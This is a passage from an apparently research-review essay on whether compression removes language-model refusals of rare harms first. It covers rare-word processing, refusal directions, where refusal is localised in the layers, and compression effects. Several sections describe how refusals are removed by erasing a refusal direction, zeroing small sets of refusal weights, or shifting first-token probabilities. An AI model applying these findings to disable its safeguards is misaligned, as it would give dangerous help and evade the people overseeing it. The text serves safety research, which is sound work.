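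### Rare, or merely hard to predict?

Even if the readings are accurate, they don't show that rarity causes the delay. If early layers favor "the" regardless of the text, "the" will seem to arrive early whenever it happens to be right. Gupta and colleagues found the same pattern when they measured the layer after which the final token stays ranked first, but a correct default would also settle early by that measure, because it never has to change.

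Frequent words are also easier to predict. Grammar alone often calls for "of" or a comma, while a noun depends on what the passage is about. But rare text can be easy to predict too, such as the rest of the name of Mongolia's capital after "Ulaan". The three-token answers in Pythia-6.9B suggest that predictability matters more than rarity in such cases. All three tokens belong to the same name, but the last emerged about 15 layers earlier than the first, once the earlier tokens had made it easy to guess. A test of rarity would have to compare frequent and infrequent tokens that the model finally predicts with equal confidence, which Gupta and colleagues did not do.

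Their "rare" group also includes fairly common tokens. It begins at the 1,001st most frequent token and makes up more than a third of ordinary text. The names of obscure compounds are far less common than most words in it, so extending the trend to them is a guess.

### Neurons that matter for rare words

Some researchers have looked for parts of the network that specialise in rare tokens. Liu, Wang and Li (2025), in *Emergent Specialization*, studied neurons, the individual units inside a feed-forward part. They fixed one neuron at a time at its average activation and measured how much the model's prediction error changed:

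Δloss(i) = E | loss with neuron i fixed − original loss |.

The measurement covered only correctly spelled English words in the less frequent half of the vocabulary. In Pythia-410M, a small model, 1.7% of the neurons had an outsized influence on these words, and 87.4% had almost none. Some of the influential neurons made rare words more likely, and others made them less likely. The group was absent early in training and emerged gradually.

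Liu and colleagues found these neurons in the final feed-forward layer, the only one they examined, which they chose because it feeds directly into the output. Their results don't show whether similar neurons are just as common at layer 5, so the neurons' location isn't strong support for P1. The experiment does suggest that an early exit would skip some neurons that adjust the probability of writing rare words.

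In the follow-up *No Clustering, No Routing*, Liu (2025) asked whether this machinery forms a separate module. In GPT-2 XL and Pythia models, the top 15 to 20 neurons were distinctly influential for rare tokens, while common tokens had no comparable group. The activations of these neurons were no more clustered than those of randomly chosen ones, which seems hard to reconcile with the earlier paper's description of a coordinated subnetwork. Rare tokens also did not take a special route through attention. The attention patterns for rare and common tokens correlated at 0.89, and switching off any single attention head reduced the activity of the special neurons by about 8% at most, compared with 42% to 45% for all the heads in a layer. Liu matched rare and common tokens for length, part of speech and position, but not for predictability, and describes the findings as correlational.

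If rare words share their pathways with common ones, no set of layers handles only rare words. Removing a late layer could still hurt rare words more, but that would be because they depend more heavily on the shared computation.

### Producing a rare word and recognising a rare concept

The experiments above all measure how the model comes to write a word. P1 concerns how the model recognizes a word that the user has already written, which happens at a different position and can happen at a different depth. In the request "Is hemlock safe to eat?", a lens applied at "hemlock" shows the model's guess about the next word, perhaps "safe", but not whether the model has connected the name with a poisonous plant.

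The difference between rare words and rare concepts is especially important for refusals, because a refusal usually opens with very common words, such as "I" and "can't". If word frequency alone determined how early in the model a word could be predicted, the opening of a refusal could appear early even when the harm was rare, so any delay would have to come from recognising the harm.

Frequency has different effects on the input side. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, trained small six-layer models and measured how much each token's vector changed from one layer to the next. Frequent tokens changed more than rare ones, although in the language model this difference shrank towards the top layers. The language model's vectors also lost information about the input token as they gained information about the next one. Rare tokens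 had more influence on the vectors of other tokens, but the researchers suspect this was due to overfitting, since the effect largely disappeared when they randomly replaced some words during training. If rare words needed more processing, one might expect their vectors to change more. However, the amount of change is only a rough guide, because a vector can change a lot without becoming more informative.

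*How is BERT surprised?* (2021) fitted a statistical model of typical token vectors at each layer of three language models and used it to score how unusual each token's vector was. The score correlated strongly with token frequency in the lower layers and less strongly in the higher ones. The vectors therefore contain signs very early that a word is rare, but this is far from representing what the word means.

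### How early layers put a split name together

Tokenizers, which cut text into tokens, usually keep common words whole and split rare ones into pieces. A model has to combine the pieces before it can use the word's meaning, a process researchers call detokenization. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) traces the idea to early-layer neurons that responded to "Libertarian", which the model received as "Libert" and "arian".

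Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) tested how well this works in *From Tokens to Words*. They took the vector at the last piece of a split word, inserted it into a prompt asking the model to repeat a word, and checked whether the model wrote the whole word. Llama2-7B did so for up to 64% of the words when the vectors came from layers 5 to 7. The method failed at every layer for about 23% of the words. Most of the rest could be recovered after three to five layers, though some needed as many as 15.

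Much of this processing seems to happen in the feed-forward parts. Kaplan and colleagues split the names of countries into pieces and asked a model for their capitals. It answered 88% correctly. Removing the few feed-forward updates that carried the country's name cut this to 41%, whereas removing the same number of random updates cut it to 74%.

In a separate test, a simple classifier tried to tell real words from shuffled nonsense by the vector at the last piece, and reached 89% accuracy at layer 13. The real words it mistook for nonsense were often rare and complex, such as "Unitarianism". Kaplan and colleagues suggest that the model may have no stored representation of such words. If so, the model never resolves some rare words, and extra layers would not help.

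Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, traced how models assemble words from tokens. They split words that are normally a single token and compared the resulting vector near the top of the network with the vector for the intact word. They measured cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. The score was 0.91 for "poor" split into "po" and "or", but only 0.48 for "error" split into "err" and "or". Such failures affect the model's output. When they split "advanced" into "advance" and "d", Llama2-7B continued with fragments such as "raft", apparently taking the "d" for the start of a new word.

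To locate the process, they copied activations from successful runs into failed ones. For two-piece words in Llama2-7B, most of the action took place at layer 1 (the second layer, as they count from zero). Attention carried a signal from the first piece to the last, and the feed-forward part combined it with the last piece. Longer words took longer, but not by much:

- With two pieces, the vector after layer 2 was enough to close 80% of the gap between a failed and a successful run.
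- With six pieces, the same point came at layer 6, about a fifth of the way through the network.

Going from two pieces to three took about three more layers, and each further piece took less than one. Twelve models assembled the pieces in the first 6% to 30% of their layers. The number of layers needed depended heavily on how a model represents word position. Models with the rotary method that Llama uses needed one to five layers, while models that learn a separate vector for each position needed five to ten.

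A rare name may therefore become available a few layers later than a common one, but the delay comes from the number of pieces the name is split into, not from its rarity. The delay also occurs in the early layers, so it gives no reason to expect that removing late layers would stop the model from reading the name. The evidence still has an important gap for P1. Busigin and Pinter needed a single-token version of each word for comparison, which excludes the technical terms and proper names that tokenizers always split. They say it is an open question whether the same mechanism handles those words.

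Work on named people, places and organisations points the same way. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (2025) found that a linear classifier could tell from early-layer vectors which entity a name referred to. *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* (2025) found no layer at which an entity's representation was complete, and described its construction as gradual. These findings are compatible, because early layers may hold enough information to tell one entity from another while later layers add what the model knows about it.

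### Facts about popular and obscure subjects

To recognise a poison, the model has to both read its name and retrieve the fact that the substance is poisonous. A delay for rare concepts seems most plausible in the retrieval step.

Bajpai, Masud and Chakraborty (2024), in *Information Anxiety in Large Language Models*, come closest to measuring whether rare concepts take more layers to resolve. They sorted factual questions by how often people viewed the Wikipedia pages on their subjects and answers. They then compared groups of 50 popular, middling and obscure questions of the same type, such as those asking for a country's capital. At each layer of several Llama-2 models, they calculated how far the predicted next token was from the correct answer. The predictions approached the correct answer at earlier layers for popular questions.

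Since only one first token counts as correct, their distance reduces to −log p, where p is the probability of that token. If the model's final probability for the right answer is 0.9 for a popular country and 0.2 for an obscure one, the distances at the last layer are about 0.1 and 1.6. The curve for the obscure country would probably be higher through much of the stack even if the model had finished retrieving both answers at layer 20. Bajpai and colleagues do not describe limiting the comparison to questions the model answered correctly, so part of the apparent delay could reflect missing knowledge rather than later retrieval. They also read the intermediate layers without a trained map, the method the tuned lens was meant to improve on.

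They also found that the models attended more to the key words of obscure questions, mostly in the middle layers. This suggests that models process obscure questions somewhat differently, but in the middle layers rather than the final ones.

When a model fails on a rare fact, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, distinguish between never having stored the fact and having stored it but being unable to recall it. They asked 13 models ten questions they had written on each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A model counts as having stored a fact if it can supply the missing piece when given the original passage up to that point, in at least one of two formats. It counts as knowing the fact if it answers all four ordinary questions about it, two in each direction (which band first played at a certain club, and where that band first played). In each case it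 must be right more than half the time.

For Gemini-3-Pro, the results for the most and least viewed fifths of the pages were:

| | Popular | Rare | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts stored | 99.5% | 94.5% | 5.0 points |
| Stored facts recalled without reasoning first | 84.6% | 63.3% | 21.3 points |

The gap in recall is striking, but the definitions exaggerate the contrast because succeeding on either of two tasks is easier than succeeding on all four questions. If the four questions were independent, success rates of 96% and 89% per question would give 85% and 63% for the full set, turning a seven-point difference into one of more than 20. Questions about the same fact are not independent, so the true per-question difference is probably larger than seven points, but the figures don't mean that the model fails an additional fifth of all questions on rare subjects.

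Letting the model reason in writing before it answered helped most with rare facts, raising recall by 20.1 points compared with 11.3 for popular ones. Extra computation therefore seems to help with rare knowledge, but here it was spread over many more tokens, each of which passes through every layer. Calderon and colleagues did not look inside the models. Rare facts may need more steps of computation without depending on later layers.

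The models that people compress to run on their own machines are also much smaller than Gemini-3-Pro, and their size still seriously limits how many facts they can store. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that the model had not stored and could not work out fell from 85% in the model with one billion weights to 23% in the one with 27 billion. Even before compression, a small model may fail to refuse a request about a rare poison because it never learned what the substance does.

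### One rare word, layer by layer

Whether rare concepts take more layers to resolve depends heavily on what "resolve" means. An example is "Unitarianism", which Kaplan and colleagues' classifier misclassified as nonsense. Suppose a 32-layer model reads the unfinished sentence "Unitarianism is a Christian movement that rejects the doctrine of the", which should continue with "Trinity". The following account is reconstructed from averages over other words, not recorded from a single run.

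The tokenizer splits the name into pieces, and the vector at the last piece initially represents only that piece. In layers 1 and 2, attention draws heavily on the earlier pieces. By about layer 5, the vector for a typical split word represents the whole word. This name may be an exception, in which case the model has to rely on the separate pieces and the phrase "Christian movement".

A lens applied to the last token of the name would show the model's prediction for the next token, perhaps "is". That word could become the top prediction at an early layer even if the model had learned nothing about Unitarianism. The feed-forward parts of the middle layers add facts associated with the name. At the end of the sentence, attention gathers the information needed for the answer, and "Trinity" becomes the top prediction around layers 15 to 20, if the model has learned the fact and the answer is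 a single token.

So the model might resolve "Unitarianism" at layer 5, if resolving only means combining the word's pieces, or at layer 20, if it means being able to name the doctrine. Refusing a dangerous request requires something in between, because the model has to identify what kind of thing the name refers to but doesn't have to write any rare word. None of these experiments measures the layer at which the model makes that identification for rare and common names it has learned equally well.

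### The strongest version of P1 that the evidence supports

P1 roughly holds for the words a model writes, in models with up to about eight billion weights. Nouns, verbs and the first words of factual answers settle in later layers than function words do, and rarer words more often belong to these groups. The most likely cause is that these words are hard to predict, and rarity is a rough proxy for that difficulty.

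For concepts in the request, only a much weaker version of the claim remains plausible. A rare name that is split into many tokens probably takes a few more early layers to assemble, and the model may never assemble some rare names. Facts about rare subjects are harder to recall, and retrieving them may take more of the middle layers, but the one direct measurement does not distinguish slow retrieval from missing knowledge. The hypothesis that cutting the last layers removes refusals of rare harms first requires a model to recognise rare concepts only in those layers, and none of this evidence shows that it does.

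## Where a model recognises harm and where it turns that into refusal

P2 is the claim that a model must resolve a rare concept before it can refuse a rare harm. Testing it requires splitting refusal into two steps. The model first represents the request as harmful, and that representation then has to affect what the model writes. Compression could break either step. The model might lose the knowledge it needs to recognise a poison, or it might still recognise the poison but help anyway because that knowledge no longer affects its behaviour.

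### The refusal direction

Much of the research on the second step builds on Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They subtracted one average of residual-stream vectors from another to find a direction associated with refusal. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) applies the same procedure to newer models and defines the direction at layer ℓ as

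r(ℓ) = (1/|R|) Σ₍x in R₎ h(ℓ, x) − (1/|N|) Σ₍x in N₎ h(ℓ, x).

R is a set of requests the model refused, N is a set it answered, and |R| and |N| are their sizes. The vector h(ℓ, x) comes from a chosen token of request x after layer ℓ. Suppose the vectors had only two numbers, with an average of (3, 1) for refused requests and (1, 1) for answered ones. The refusal direction would be (2, 0), so only the first number would distinguish the groups.

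Arditi and colleagues tested the direction on 100 harmful instructions. The unmodified chat models refused nearly all of them, but gave unsafe answers once the researchers erased the direction from the residual stream. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless instructions. The researchers concluded that this single direction is necessary and sufficient for refusal. They erased it at every layer, so this result doesn't show at which layers refusal forms.

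The formula also gives rare harms little weight. If one in a thousand refused requests concerns an obscure poison, that request contributes only a thousandth of the first average. The resulting direction mainly reflects common harms, and a rare harm could have a different direction without noticeably changing it.

### Can a model recognise harm without refusing?

When a user sends a request, the software adds a few formatting tokens that mark the end of the user's turn and the start of the assistant's. Jiachen Zhao and colleagues (2025), whose work *Minionese* (2026) summarises, found a direction for harmfulness at the end of the instruction and a different direction for refusal at the formatting tokens after it. Their interventions showed that the two directions are separable. Some attacks suppressed the refusal while the model still represented the request as harmful.

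Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, separated recognising harm from refusing by setting small groups of weights to zero and measuring how each removal affected several abilities, including refusing harmful requests and judging whether a request was harmful. The accuracy figures below average a model's success on harmful requests and on harmless counterparts, so a model that always gave the same verdict would score 50%.

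| Weights removed | Llama-3.1-8B refuses | Llama-3.1-8B judges correctly | Qwen2.5-14B refuses | Qwen2.5-14B judges correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 98.5% | 100% | 99.5% |
| Refusal (small set) | 6% | 80% | 4% | 81.5% |
| Refusal (much larger set) | 11% | 68% | 19% | 53% |
| Producing harmful answers | 99% | 84% | 100% | 89% |
| Judging harm | no selective removal found | no selective removal found | 81% | 50% |

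Removing the small set of refusal weights almost eliminated refusals, but both models still judged about 80% of requests correctly, so they could recognise much of the harm that they no longer refused. The separation is far from complete, however, since removing more weights reduced Qwen's accuracy in judging requests almost to chance. The accuracy figures are also not perfectly comparable, because in the first and fourth rows the researchers supplied the opening of the answer so that the model would give a verdict instead of refusing to discuss the request.

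The last row is the most relevant to P2. After this removal, Qwen never called a harmful request harmful when asked, yet it still refused 81% of harmful requests. Its refusals may rely on cues other than the judgement that the request is harmful, which would count against P2. Alternatively, the removal may have damaged only Qwen's ability to report a judgement that it still made internally. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. The requests came from AdvBench, an older collection that mostly uses plainly harmful wording, so they contained plenty of cues besides the concept itself. None of these studies replaced a rare name with an invented one to see whether refusals persisted, so P2 remains untested for requests that depend on a rare name, where it matters most.

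Orgad and colleagues could not remove Llama's ability to judge harm without also damaging its factual recall and coherence. This suggests that, at least in Llama, recognising harm depends on much the same weights as understanding language in general. If so, compression that preserves general ability might also preserve recognition of familiar harms. To recognise obscure harms, the model would also have to retain the specific fact that makes the request dangerous.

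### Which layers carry refusal

*Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* (2025), an influential study, located refusal in consecutive layers near the middle of the model. In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce both parts of its argument.

The first part compares pairs of requests layer by layer, using the vector at the last token. Some pairs contain two harmless requests, and others contain one harmless and one harmful request. In the first few layers, both kinds of pair are about equally similar. In the middle layers, the mixed pairs become less similar than the harmless ones, and then the gap levels off. Li and colleagues found the same three phases at similar depths when they repeated the analysis with nine new sets of harmful questions on four models. This is good evidence that models come to distinguish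 harmful from harmless requests in the middle layers, although part of the gap could reflect differences in topic rather than harmfulness.

The second part of the argument, which sets exact boundaries, has weaker support. The original researchers strengthened or weakened candidate layers and counted how many of 731 harmless but alarming-sounding questions the model then refused. Li and colleagues could not reproduce these counts. When they used other sets of questions, the effect peaked at different layers, ranging from 16 to 29 for Llama 2. Their results support a broad middle region rather than exact boundaries.

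#### Transplanting refusal into an untrained model

Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, studied two pairs of models with identical architectures, in which only one member of each pair had received safety training. They copied selected weights from the safety-trained model into its partner and counted how many harmful requests the partner then refused. They tested only requests that the safety-trained model refused and its partner had originally answered.

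Refusal depended far more on the feed-forward weights than on the attention weights. In the largest test, with 100 harmful requests, copying all the feed-forward weights produced 61 refusals, and copying all the attention weights produced 8. The safety-trained model refused all 100 by construction, so about 30 refusals appeared only when both kinds of weights were present. Copying the feed-forward weights also made the model refuse 33 of 100 harmless requests.

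Zong and colleagues then copied feed-forward weights in blocks of four layers. Layers 8 to 11 came first in all six of their searches for the most useful block, and they take this as evidence that refusal is concentrated there. The consistency is notable, but in each search this block led the runner-up by only one refusal out of 30 or tied with it. They broke ties by choosing the block that gave more safe answers of other kinds. In the test with 100 requests, layers 8 to 11 produced 13 refusals and the next best block, layers 20 to 23, produced 11.

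Other results from the same experiments suggest that refusal is spread more widely across the layers. Adding the best remaining block each time raised the number of refusals from 13 to 29, 42, 52, 54 and 64, before the seventh and last block lowered it to 61. No single block comes close to producing all the refusals alone, and the blocks clearly interact. In this pair of models, copying the upper half of the layers produced 44 refusals and copying the lower half only 24, even though layers 8 to 11 are in the lower half. In the other pair, copying the lower half produced 18 refusals out of 30 on one set of requests, and copying the upper half produced none.

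#### Finding the smallest range that matters

Orgad and colleagues searched for the shortest run of consecutive layers in which removing refusal weights had about the same effect as removing them throughout the model. They decided in advance to call a run localised only if it covered at most a quarter of the model's layers. In all three of their models, five to seven layers were enough. The table compares these runs with the block that Zong and colleagues identified, with layers numbered from zero.

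| Model | Number of layers | Method | Layers found | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and its safety-trained partner | 28 | Transplanting | 8–11 | 29–43% |
| Llama-3.1-8B and its safety-trained partner | 32 | Transplanting | 8–11 | 25–38% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 32 | Removing | 11–15 | 34–50% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 48 | Removing | 24–29 | 50–63% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 64 | Removing | 40–46 | 63–73% |

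Removal shows where damage is enough to stop refusal, while transplanting shows which weights can create it in a model without safety training. Refusal can depend on many parts of a model and still fail when one of them is damaged, so a narrow range from removal is compatible with a wide spread from transplanting.

All the ranges end before the last quarter of the model's layers. This matters for P1 because attention at a given layer can read only what earlier layers have produced, including at other positions in the text. If Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct connected the name of an obscure compound with poison only at layer 25, that information could not affect refusal weights in layers 11 to 15 until the model had written some text and begun to process it. So if the model refuses a rare harm from the first word, recognises it by concept and uses the same refusal weights as for common harms, it must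 have recognised the concept by about the middle layer.

This argument weakens the idea that models recognise rare harms in their last layers, but those layers are still needed to turn the result into words, so deleting them could disrupt every refusal. Models might also process rare harms in later layers than common ones, which tests on common harms would miss. Experiments that skip or restore single layers test these possibilities more directly.

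Producing harmful answers was much less localised than refusing. Orgad and colleagues ran a similar search on the weights behind harmful answers and found that, in either Qwen model, no half of the layer stack reproduced the full effect. In Llama, the smallest successful range covered 16 of the 32 layers. Damage to a few layers could therefore plausibly remove a model's refusals while leaving most of its ability to give harmful help.

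### The first words of a reply

Qi and colleagues found that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a reply. That result concerns position in the reply, so it does not show which layers matter.

Refusals could still be vulnerable to compression because they depend heavily on the first few tokens of the reply. Suppose a model gives a probability of 60% to a token that opens a refusal and 40% to one that opens a helpful answer. If the software always picks the likelier token, the model refuses. If compression shifts the probabilities by 12 points, to 48% and 52%, the model starts to help, and it may not switch back to refusing because safety training barely affected the later tokens. This could happen with a common harm as easily as with a rare one if the original probabilities were equally close.

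Training can make a model suppress unsafe text further into a reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared a staged training method with standard preference training, which teaches a model to favour one reply over another. It measured how strongly each method suppressed each token in 200 unsafe replies. Total suppression was about three times as large with the staged method. Between tokens 20 and 100, average suppression was 3.3 with standard training and 9.0 with the staged method. The comparison doesn't show which layers produced the improvement.

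Recognition of harm seems to last longer in a reply than refusal does, so a model may still recognise harm while writing a harmful answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the tokens that normally open the assistant's turn at various points in a reply, and tested how well a simple classifier could tell harmful from harmless cases at each point. The inserted tokens gave a much clearer signal than the words of the reply, and the signal grew stronger further into the text. But these tokens normally come just before a reply, so the classifier may also be detecting a readiness to refuse.

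### Do all harms share one mechanism?

Whether a rare harm can have its own weak point depends partly on how many mechanisms it shares with common harms. The single direction of Arditi and colleagues suggests that they share a great deal. But according to *Minionese*, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) later argued that whole families of directions, which they describe as multi-dimensional cones, can control refusal.

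*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) found a different direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal. Some kinds had nothing to do with harm, such as refusals of requests that were underspecified or beyond the model's abilities. The directions for safety and content policy refusals were closer to one another than to the directions for these. The study also broke the activations down into simpler features and found a core shared by the different kinds of refusal, along with features specific to each kind, which mostly shaped the style of the refusal. Pushing a model along any of the directions had much the same trade-off between more refusals and more false refusals.

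#### Weights that produce harmful answers

The strongest evidence of sharing comes from Orgad and colleagues, but it concerns harmful answers, not refusals. Using versions of each model with weakened refusals, they collected harmful answers to 412 requests. They estimated how much each weight contributed to those answers and set the weights that contributed most to zero, except those that also mattered for ordinary tasks. This removed 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights, or roughly 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with eight billion.

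With refusals disabled, removing this small set of weights cut the models' scores on an automated measure of harmfulness by 92% to 97% but lowered their accuracy on trivia questions by no more than 10 points. Removing a random set of weights with similar sizes and locations changed almost nothing.

Orgad and colleagues tested whether a model uses the same weights for different harms. They identified weights using requests from one category and measured the effect on another, after excluding requests that belonged to both. Weights identified from malware requests, for instance, also mattered for hate speech and for instructions on physical harm. The effect carried over between almost all the pairs of categories tested. The sets of weights for different harms also overlapped substantially, but hardly at all with the weights for trivia questions.

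Safety training seems to create much of this separation between harmful and ordinary abilities. Removing weights, while lowering trivia accuracy by no more than five points, reduced harmfulness by 92.2% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct but by only 47.5% in the version without instruction and safety training. Orgad and colleagues suggest that the effect is closely tied to the topics a model has learned to refuse. Consistent with this, the removal raised Llama's refusals of harmless questions about financial advice, which is close to some topics it had learned to refuse, from 2.3% to 70.1%. A harm that safety training never covered might therefore lie partly outside the shared set. Nobody has tested this, and it would be hard to test with Orgad and colleagues' method because they compared categories only where at least 50 requests remained.

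#### Weights that produce refusals

Li and colleagues studied the refusal side. They applied several published methods for finding "safety regions", the weights on which safe behaviour supposedly depends, to ten datasets each. If these regions were a fixed property of the model, every dataset should pick out nearly the same weights. They measured agreement by intersection over union,

IoU = (number of weights in all ten regions) / (number of weights in at least one region),

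which is 1 if the regions are identical and 0 if no weight belongs to all of them. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, one method gave an IoU of 0.29. This fell to 0.18 when they excluded weights that also mattered for harmless requests. Across the methods and models, the figures before this exclusion mostly lay between 0.28 and 0.72. Li and colleagues conclude that current methods don't find a stable region independent of the dataset.

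The low figures are weaker evidence against a shared mechanism than they look, because the IoU of ten regions can be low even when they share most of their weights. Suppose each region contains 100 weights, of which 80 belong to all ten regions and 20 occur in no other. The intersection is 80 and the union is 80 + 10 × 20 = 280, so the IoU is 0.29. If the regions' other weights overlap more, the same IoU implies a smaller core of weights shared by all ten. For ten regions of equal size, an IoU of 0.29 is compatible with a core of about 29% to 80% of each region.

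Overlap in weights is also an imperfect measure of shared function. In one check, Orgad and colleagues left the highest-ranked weights for harmful answers in place and removed the next-ranked set. The two sets shared no weights, but removing either reduced harmful answers, though removing the second set had less effect. Two harms could likewise yield different lists of weights and still rely on the same process. Li and colleagues measured only how far the lists overlapped. A better test would remove the refusal weights found for one harm and count refusals of another, as Orgad and colleagues did for harmful answers.

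They also built datasets that each covered one category of harm, with 128 or 200 examples per category. Categories with more similar requests had more similar safety regions under one family of methods, with correlations of 0.51 to 0.77, but the correlations were only 0.12 to 0.28 under another method. The higher correlations are a hint that a harm unlike the usual safety examples may depend on somewhat different weights. But they come from only five categories, and the ten pairs these form are not independent because each category appears in four of them.

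#### Do hazards differ in depth?

*DANGERLENS* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) examined both layer depth and type of hazard. It compared pairs of small Qwen models that refused almost equally well, though one model in each pair had trained on harmful examples before its safety training. At various layers, the study read off the 20 words that ranked highest in the model's internal state and counted those that named a harmful goal or a means to it. This measure shows which hazardous ideas are accessible inside a model that refuses, but not how the model forms its refusal.

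The earlier harmful training generally left more such words accessible, most clearly in the intermediate and later layers. The difference varied by hazard without a stable pattern. For cyber abuse, it was +0.183 words in the model with four billion weights and −0.066 in the one with seven billion. The main results cover the eight hazards only within a single depth band, from 45% to 90% of the way through the layers, and the layer-by-layer curves are averaged over all the hazards. They can't show whether one hazard becomes accessible in later layers than another, as a link between rarity and depth would require.

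#### How rare were the categories?

None of these studies chose its categories by frequency. Orgad and colleagues tested adult content, hate speech, malware, physical harm and privacy violations. Yang and colleagues included privacy violations and self-harm. Privacy violations and self-harm come closest to rare harms, but only in the sense that older evaluation sets neglected them. Li and colleagues included human trafficking and threats to national security, but they could use only categories with enough examples to fill a dataset. The methods therefore tend to exclude the rare harms that the hypothesis is about.

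### Where a rare harm could fail

If all harms share the same refusal mechanism, then refusals of rare harms can be especially fragile only because of an earlier step. Either the model doesn't recognise the harm as reliably, or the connection between recognition and refusal is weaker. The second possibility fits what Aziz and colleagues found in low-resource languages, where models still distinguished harmful requests but refused far fewer of them. It is unknown whether the same happens with rare topics.

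A weak connection could make rare refusals fail first even if compression damaged every part of the model equally. Suppose a model refuses when the harm signal multiplied by the strength of the shared mechanism exceeds 1. A common harm sends a signal of 3 and a rare one a signal of 1.5. At the full strength of 1, the model refuses both. If compression reduces the strength to 0.6, the products are 1.8 and 0.9, and the model refuses only the common harm. This argument requires only that rare harms start with smaller refusal margins, not P1 or special damage to rare knowledge. None of these studies measured those margins.

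The same example shows how a shared mechanism can protect rare refusals. If compression left the mechanism and the signals intact, the model would still refuse the rare harm, even if little of the safety data covered it. If the strength fell to 0.3, both products would drop below 1 and the model would refuse neither harm, so a test that used only heavy compression would not show which refusal failed first.

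If refusal is instead partly specific to each harm, compression might damage the few weights that connect a rare harm to refusal while leaving common refusals intact. Neither the average refusal rate nor a refusal direction calculated mostly from common harms would be likely to reveal the loss. The evidence so far makes a shared core more likely than wholly separate mechanisms, but it comes from well-represented harms, which are the most likely to share that core.

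## Whether compression erases rare knowledge first

P3 is the claim that compression damages late computation, or computation that handles rare cases, more than the rest. Factual questions are a convenient way to test this because researchers can estimate how popular a fact is and check whether a compressed model still answers correctly. In models with eight or nine billion weights, accuracy on rare facts usually falls by a smaller proportion than accuracy on common ones, which is evidence against P3, but several experiments on smaller models, or with other kinds of compression, support it.

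### The image classifiers behind the belief

The belief that compression forgets the tail comes largely from work on image classifiers. Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, trained 30 classifiers without pruning and 30 more at each of several levels of pruning. For every test image they found the modal label, the one that the largest number of the 30 models chose. They called an image a pruning-identified exemplar if the modal label changed:

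PIE(x, t) = 1 if y(x, t) ≠ y(x, 0), and 0 otherwise,

where y(x, t) is the modal label of image x among models with a share t of their weights removed. Taking the modal label of 30 models filters out much of the randomness of single training runs.

On ImageNet, a collection of photographs, removing 90% of the weights lowered accuracy only from 76.7% to 72.6%. Yet for 10.3% of the test images, the pruned models' most common prediction differed from the unpruned models', and even the unpruned models classified only about 40% of these images correctly. Hooker and colleagues concluded that compression reduces accuracy on less frequent examples.

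For ImageNet, their evidence concerns difficulty more than frequency. In a sample of the images, 85 people judged the official label wrong or inadequate for 20% of the exemplars and 9% of other images. The exemplars also more often showed several objects or required a fine distinction, such as bassinet or cradle. Some exemplars were probably just borderline cases. Storing the weights in 16 bits instead of 32 left accuracy almost unchanged but still produced 2,019 exemplars, about 4% of the test set. D'souza, Nussbaum and colleagues (2021), in *A Tale Of Two Long Tails*, later showed that difficult images are easily mistaken for rare ones. They trained classifiers on data containing both rare and deliberately mislabelled images, and by the end of ordinary training the two kinds could not be distinguished by the model's confidence.

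Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020), in *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, gave a more direct link to frequency. They trained classifiers to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, where blond men made up only 0.85% of the training set. Removing 95% of the weights raised the false-positive rate by 49.5% for men and by 6.3% for women. These figures are less telling than they look. A false positive is a person who is not blond, so the rate for men does not describe the rare group, and it rose by less than half a percentage point from a base of 0.93%. The share of blond people whom the models recognised is more informative. It can be worked out from the reported error rates:

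| | Blond men | Blond women |
|---|---|---|
| Share of training images | 0.85% | 14% |
| Recognised before pruning | 37% | 81% |
| Recognised after 95% pruning | 32% | 73% |
| Retention | 0.86 | 0.90 |

The rare group's accuracy fell by fewer percentage points but by a slightly larger share of its original value. This modestly supports P3, though the pruning was far heavier than language models can usually undergo and still work.

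### Rare and common facts in larger language models

Wu and colleagues tested whether compression erases rare knowledge first in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B-it. They applied 11 methods of quantization, weight pruning and layer removal at various strengths, without further training to recover lost performance, and asked each model short factual questions from two collections. PopQA contains about 14,000 questions, which they divided into thirds by how often people view the subject's Wikipedia page. Head-to-Tail contains 18,171 questions about films, books, academic work and general topics, grouped by measures such as page traffic and ratings.

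For each popularity group g, they calculated retention r(g), which is compressed accuracy divided by original accuracy, and a relative shift:

RS(g) = 100 × (r(g) − r),

where r is the retention over all the questions together. A positive shift means that the group kept more of its accuracy than the model did overall.

Suppose that accuracy falls from 50% to 40% on common facts and from 20% to 18% on rare ones, with equally many questions in each group. Retention is 0.80 for common facts and 0.90 for rare ones. Overall accuracy falls from 35% to 29%, so overall retention r is about 0.83 and the shifts are −2.9 and +7.1 points. The rare group has lost less in both points and proportion, but the compressed model still answers only 18% of rare questions correctly, against 40% of common ones. The positive shift is larger because overall retention is an average weighted by original accuracy, so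 it lies closer to the retention of the group that was more accurate originally.

On PopQA, rare facts had higher retention than common facts in 104 of 105 combinations of model and setting. The size of the difference depended on the method:

| Compression | Shift for rare facts | Shift for common facts |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit quantization (GPTQ, AWQ, OmniQuant) | within 5.3 points of zero | within 5.3 points of zero |
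| Removing 50% of weights anywhere | +16.5 to +28.4 | −13.8 to −1.3 |
| Removing weights in a fixed pattern (2:4 or 4:8) | +22.7 to +39.5 | −14.4 to −3.6 |

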